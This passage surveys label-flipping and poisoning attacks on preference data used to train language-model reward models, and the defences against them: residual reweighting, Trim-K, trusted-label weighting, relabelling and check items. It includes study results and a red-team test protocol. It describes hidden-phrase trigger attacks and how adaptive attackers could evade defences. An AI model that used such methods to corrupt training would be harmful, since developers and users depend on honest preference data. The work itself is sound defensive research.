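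*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues showing that an attacker who adds new comparisons may need many of them to mislead training. Flipping existing labels is more efficient, because each flip removes an honest label and adds a false one. Promoting a single answer is also easier than changing a model's general behavior.

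### How standard defences fared

Wu and colleagues tested a filter that removes the comparisons with the largest losses and retrains the reward model, much like the DPO filter compared with R3M earlier. They let it remove 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker had flipped, but a team on a real project wouldn't know how many were flipped.

On the language task, the defence had no significant effect on the best attacks, even when only 0.3% of labels were flipped. It also made little difference on most of the robot tasks and on Amazon reviews, but it helped somewhat on Atari games. One would expect such weak results if the first model had already learned the false preference.

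Two other defences did no better on the language task. Spectral outlier removal, which removes comparisons with unusual features, was generally the weakest method on Atari games. ALIBI adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it, which limits the influence of any one label. It worked best outside language. With 10% of the Amazon labels flipped, it reduced the success rate of promotion from 100% to about 60%. It reduced the success rate of the reverse attack, which lowers a good answer's score, to about 40%. A fourth method, Meta-Sift, needed too much computation to run on the language model.

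Methods designed for random label noise also offer little protection. Fu and colleagues attacked a 7-billion-parameter model trained with each of five preference methods, using a hidden phrase to make its answers less helpful or more harmful. The attack's average effect was 30.0 points with plain DPO and 28.6 with rDPO, whose uniform correction can't do much about errors concentrated on one kind of prompt. IPO was the most resistant, at 22.7 points. Fu and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because IPO overfits less, but the model's behaviour without the phrase also changed more with IPO than with the other methods.

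A newer approach avoids weights that depend on labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) starts from a property of linear scores. Flipping a label reverses the direction of its gradient and changes its residual from σ(−margin) to σ(margin). These two residuals sum to 1, so the flip changes the total gradient by exactly the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the current scores are. The possible damage from a flip therefore depends on the distance between the answers' features, not on the residual.

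The Trim-K method discards the K comparisons with the largest distances before training, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. Annotators can't change the weights through their choices, because reversing a label leaves the distance unchanged. However, Trim-K discards many sound labels without trying to identify the false ones.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, using a small model that was linear in fixed text features. They measured the gap between the trained model's probabilities and those of a model trained on clean labels. When the attack flipped the comparisons with the largest distances, the gap was 0.155 for plain DPO and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the easiest possible case for Trim-K, because it discards exactly the comparisons that the attacker flipped.

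The benefit was much smaller against an attack aimed at a specific behaviour. Yang and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and got 0.1296 without trimming and 0.1176 with trimming. At smaller attack budgets, the lost information and the penalty could do more harm than the attack.

Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any set of up to K flips can change the gradient, even if the attacker knows the trimming rule. But the explicit formula for this limit always gives a value at least as large as the one for DPO with no defence, because it includes the same worst-case harm from K flips and adds the possible harm from discarding sound labels. The formula therefore can't be used to show that trimming helps, and they acknowledge that their guarantees don't rank the methods.

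The attacks in their experiments did not adapt to the defence. Wu and colleagues likewise tested defences against attacks designed for undefended training. An attacker who knew that a project discounted large residuals could choose flips that the first fit would already favour. The published success rates don't show how much more effective that would be.

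## What would make the weights more trustworthy?

Weights become more trustworthy when they draw on more than the model's disagreement with a label. Cross-fitting, staged caps and robust starting points make better use of that disagreement, but they still give more weight to annotators who agree with the model when the model is wrong. The extra information can come from the features of the answers, an assumed limit on the number of flipped labels, a small set of trusted labels, or more people's judgments. Trusted labels have the best results so far on language reward models, although they only protect the topics they cover.

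### Weights fixed before the label arrives

Annotators can't earn weight by agreeing with the model if the project sets the weight before seeing the label. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do this for a system that learns by trial and error while a person compares each new attempt with a fixed reference attempt. Let z be the difference between the two attempts' features. Before the person answers, the method computes

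u = √(zᵀA⁻¹z), where A = λI + κ × (the sum of w·z·zᵀ over earlier comparisons),

and gives the comparison the weight

w = min(1, χ/u).

The matrix A records which directions in feature space earlier comparisons have covered, so u is large when z points in a direction they have not covered. The constant λ sets A's starting value, κ is the lowest slope of σ over the possible score differences, and χ is a threshold chosen in advance.

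Reversing the answer changes the label's pull by w·z. Measured with A⁻¹, this change has length w·u, which the rule keeps at or below χ. C flipped labels can therefore add at most χC to the bound on the coefficient error, even if the attacker sees each honest answer before deciding whether to reverse it. The rule, which Ni and Lai adapted from work by Di, He and Gu, protects against leverage, while R3M and RW-DPO do not.

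The guarantee requires a known upper limit C and scores that are linear in fixed features. The experiments were also small, with two reward features, nine options and 6,000 rounds. Under four kinds of attack with up to 20 flips, the weighted method's total loss from poor choices averaged about 2,600 to 2,700, compared with 5,370 to 5,500 for a version that gave every comparison full weight and used a wider error bound to account for flips. A version with no correction for flips sometimes made better choices than either, but its error bounds became unreliable, and at 80 flips they failed in every run.

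Rare topics are affected most. Suppose a dataset has 40,000 comparisons, 1,000 features and at most 1,000 flips. If true score differences stay within 1, Ni and Lai's formula gives a χ of about 0.1. A topic with its own feature of length 1 then starts with a weight of 0.1, so its first ten labels together count about as much as one ordinary label. Its comparisons reach full weight only after about 900 have been included.

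This limits the attack described earlier, in which eight of a topic's ten labels were hostile. Ni and Lai's estimator includes a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero. With that penalty and equal weights, the hostile margin would be 0.90, and the rule reduces it to about 0.25. The margin from an honest eight-to-two majority would shrink just as much, so the model learns little about the topic either way. People who write their own prompts could also raise the weights on a topic by submitting many comparisons about it.

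### Preparing for a fixed number of flips

Trim-K, the method from Yang and colleagues that discards the K comparisons with the largest feature distances, also ignores the labels. It then minimises the ordinary DPO loss over the remaining N − K comparisons. For any set of up to K flips, the resulting gradient differs from the gradient on clean data by at most

B + K·δ/(N − K),

where B is the error from discarding sound comparisons and δ is the most that flipping any one remaining label could change its gradient. The proof covers linear scores with fixed features. In a neural network those effects change during training, so a ranking computed at the start may not stay valid.

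A softer version keeps every comparison but reduces the weights of the top K. The comparison with the rth largest distance gets a weight of e^(−(K+1−r)/τ), where τ controls how gentle the reduction is. With the experimental settings of K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the comparison with the largest distance keeps 9% of its weight, and one halfway down the group keeps 30%. Either version can be combined with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits how far the remaining flipped labels can pull the model but also limits how much it learns when the labels are clean.

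The table gives each model's distance from one trained with plain DPO on clean labels, so lower is better. In every column except the first, 30% of the labels were flipped. In the targeted attack, the attacker picks a model to aim for, then repeatedly flips the label that brings the total gradient closest to what that model requires.

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Largest distances flipped | Targeted attack |
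|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

The DR-DPO row is the most relevant to reweighting by residuals. With the setting used here, DR-DPO weights each comparison in proportion to σ(margin), one of the rules discussed earlier. Under the targeted attack, it was more than three times as far from the clean model as DPO with no defence. Yang and colleagues give the familiar explanation that honest comparisons can lose weight once a model has fitted the flipped labels. But the near-zero result on clean labels is surprising, because such weights should exaggerate the scores even when every annotator is honest.

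KLDPO instead gives more weight to comparisons with large losses. It held up well against the targeted attack, but even with no flips it was 0.089 from the clean model. rDPO, which was given the true flip rate, was easily the best method against random flips but the worst against the targeted attack. Trim-K without the penalty did worse than plain DPO under that attack because it discarded only 42% of the flipped comparisons.

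Trim-K also needs a value for K. For the first column, the researchers gave it the actual number of flips, which was zero. When they set K to 48,000 on clean data, Trim-K's distance rose to 0.018 and the softer version's to 0.007. In another experiment, with 20% of labels flipped, they chose K by measuring how close each model came to the clean one on held-out comparisons. A real project has no clean model, so it couldn't do this. Even with this advantage, only 15 of the 36 chosen values were large enough to cover the actual number of flips, as the guarantee requires.

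### Learning weights from trusted labels

A small set of reliable comparisons can show whether a training label helps the model, regardless of its residual. Driss and colleagues start with equal weights, train for a while, and measure the reward model's loss on the reliable set. They then work backwards through the training steps to calculate how that loss would change if each comparison's weight were slightly higher. They adjust each weight in the direction that lowers the loss and continue training.

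This method reduced the loss on separate test comparisons from 0.663 to 0.557, using about 156,000 comparisons from Arena and a trusted set of 6,796 science, mathematics and coding comparisons. Much of the gain may come from favouring relevant data, since Arena covers many other subjects. When the researchers mixed in the 10,000 comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversaries, the weights of those comparisons fell during training, and the weighted models recovered the lost performance in almost every mixture. This is encouraging evidence that the method can handle real hostile labels, but the bots had not tried to evade it.

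Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, combine trusted labels with a rule that resembles reweighting by residuals. They run the reward model several times with random parts switched off. The variance of its predictions gives an uncertainty v, and the gap between the average prediction and the label, divided by the range of the predictions, gives a disagreement q. Each example starts with the weight

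w₀ = e^(v − γq),

where γ sets how much disagreement counts. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a validation set, with a penalty for moving far from w₀.

The uncertainty term is meant to separate hard examples from wrong ones. In a check on human ratings, examples whose answers had similar ratings averaged 0.23 for uncertainty and 0.34 for disagreement. Examples with artificial noise in their ratings averaged 0.14 for uncertainty and 0.62 for disagreement. With γ = 1, those averages give a weight of 0.90 for the closely rated examples and 0.62 for the noisy ones, so the rule tends to keep most of the weight on hard examples but also leaves noisy ones with much of their influence.

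Tuning on the validation set helped more than this rule for starting weights. On RewardBench, ordinary training scored 85.3, the starting weights alone 86.4, tuning alone 89.1, and both together 90.2. The versions without tuning trained on the validation examples too, so the gain doesn't come from extra data. With 10,000 validation examples, tuning increased the time for each pass over the data from 2.4 to 3.5 hours.

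DORM's results on flipped labels are less impressive. Before any labels were flipped, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 69.5 with DORM and 66.8 with ordinary training. After the researchers flipped 10,000 of the 50,000 training labels, the scores were 65.6 and 62.0, so 2.7 points of DORM's 3.6-point lead existed before the flips. According to Zhang and colleagues, their implementation gives one weight to each source dataset, so it can't treat a flipped label differently from a sound one in the same source. The model also learns to predict ratings rather than to fit the Bradley–Terry model.

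Both methods depend on the small set being trustworthy. If that set contains nothing on a topic or anything related to it, hostile labels on that topic barely affect the trusted loss, so their weights hardly change. A topic with ten of 40,000 comparisons has a 47% chance of being absent from a random trusted set of 3,000. The team therefore has to choose the topics deliberately, starting with those that someone might want to distort, and collect several labels for each comparison.

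Driss and colleagues found that with 3,000 expert comparisons as the target for the weights, the first few adjustments improved the test loss but later ones overfitted the target. They also found that adding more trusted labels to the target isn't always the best use of them. With every budget of trusted comparisons they tried, using 250 to set the weights and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than training on all of them.

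### Collecting better labels

How much another label helps depends on how close the answers are. The table assumes a true margin of 1.

| Honest labels per pair | Majority favours the better answer | What the extra labels add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | – |
| 2, with a coin toss when they disagree | 73% | The 61% of pairs on which both agree are right 88% of the time |
| 3 | 82% | Every pair has a majority |
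| 5 | 88% | |

A second label identifies the doubtful pairs but doesn't make the majority more accurate. A third label decides those pairs. Labelling every pair three times costs three times as much, or reduces the number of different pairs by two-thirds at the same cost. Having fewer pairs is a serious drawback for a reward model that has to generalise to new answers, so it makes sense to save repeated labels for the trusted set and for topics at risk.

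More labels from other people mainly improve the estimate of the scores. They provide little evidence about whether the first label was flipped, because once the scores are known, a second person's honest choice doesn't depend on what happened to the first person's label. Asking the same person again tests for slips more directly, but honest people change their answers so often that one change is weak evidence.

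Relabelling flagged comparisons can help more than deleting them, but replacing the old labels with new ones creates a bias. Suppose all the annotators are honest and a project flags every label that contradicts the model at a margin of 1. It would flag the 27% of labels that favour the worse answer. If new annotators replace those labels, only 27% of the replacements will favour that answer, which leaves 7% overall. The reward model would then learn a margin of 2.55 instead of 1, a larger exaggeration than R3M's. Keeping the old labels and adding the new ones avoids this bias, because the split stays at 73 to 27.

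Collecting more labels dilutes the flipped ones without removing them, and the new labels can also be used to test the reward model. If the model is right, about 27% of new honest labels should contradict it on pairs where it predicts a margin of 1. If 60% do, the model is probably wrong on those pairs and the flags are unreliable. This test could reveal a hostile majority of labelers on a rare topic, provided the project chooses the new labelers at random.

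Random assignment works less well when only a few people are qualified. If 30% of a topic's available specialists are hostile, they have about a 5% chance of supplying six or more of its ten labels, compared with three in a million in the earlier example. Limiting each person to one label on each small topic would force an attacker to control more accounts. Limiting each person's total weight does the same for the whole dataset, but it means recruiting more people or giving less weight to good work from the busiest annotators. Neither limit helps much on a public site where one person can open many accounts.

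Hidden check items are comparisons with known answers, mixed in with the rest. If the true margin is 4, an honest annotator answers each one correctly 98% of the time. If the project rejects anyone who misses more than one of ten, it catches 99% of annotators who click at random and wrongly rejects 1.3% of honest ones. Ten items are 5% of the work for an annotator who labels 200 comparisons and 40% for one who labels 25.

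Check items are much less effective against annotators who lie on only one topic. If 5% of that topic's comparisons are check items, an annotator who lies on ten comparisons has a 40% chance of hitting at least one check item. If no check items cover the topic, the liar passes. Check items should also be limited to questions with a right answer, such as whether a program works, because on matters of taste they would reject annotators who sincerely disagree.

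### A test before relying on the weights

A team can measure most of these risks by deliberately flipping some of the preference labels in its own data. Small reward models should be enough for most runs, since weights that Driss and colleagues learned with a 0.5-billion-parameter model still helped larger ones.

1. Set aside trusted comparisons that cover the important topics, with several labels each. Keep them out of both training and the choice of weights.
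2. Train with and without the weighting rule on the data as it stands. This shows what the rule costs when nobody has planted anything.
3. Make three kinds of corrupted copy. In the first, flip 5%, 10% or 20% of labels at random. In the second, flip labels according to a feature, for example whenever the worse answer is much longer. In the third, flip most of the labels on one small topic, spread over several annotators whose other labels remain honest.
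4. Run the whole weighting procedure on each copy and record detection, swamping and precision at several points in training.
5. Compare the average weight of unflipped labels across groups of annotators, topics and answer lengths.
6. Shuffle the final weights at random among the comparisons and train again.
7. Compare all the models on the trusted comparisons, overall and on the attacked topic. Then use each reward model to choose the best of many answers, and have people judge the choices.

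The team should compare precision with the flip rate, which is the precision that random flagging would achieve. Measured precision tends to be slightly too low because some labels the team counts as correct were already wrong.

The comparison by group can reveal harm that doesn't show up in an average. Driss and colleagues saw something similar when they tested other methods that score each training pair and keep only the most useful. In the tenth of pairs ranked highest by one of these methods, TracIn, the annotator had preferred the shorter answer 81% of the time, compared with 40% in the full data. The reward model trained on that tenth had a test loss of 1.74, far worse than the 0.69 from giving every pair even odds.

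Shuffling the weights shows whether it matters which comparisons lose weight. Yang and colleagues ran a version of this control by discarding the same number of comparisons at random, with the penalty in place. Trim-K beat random deletion under both deliberate attacks but did slightly worse on clean data and under random flips. If a rule based on residuals worked equally well with shuffled weights, that would suggest that the benefit comes from something other than finding flipped labels.

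With 1,000 trusted comparisons, a model's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so detecting small gains requires more comparisons or repeated runs. A reversed preference on one topic is easier to detect. At a margin of 1, it would lower accuracy against single honest labels from 73% to 27%, and 50 trusted comparisons on that topic are enough to reveal the drop.

For the last round, someone who knows the weighting rule should choose which labels to flip, favouring close calls and cues that the first fit already rewards. If a rule handles random flips but fails this round, it may still be useful against careless annotators, but a team shouldn't rely on it where anyone has a reason to lie.
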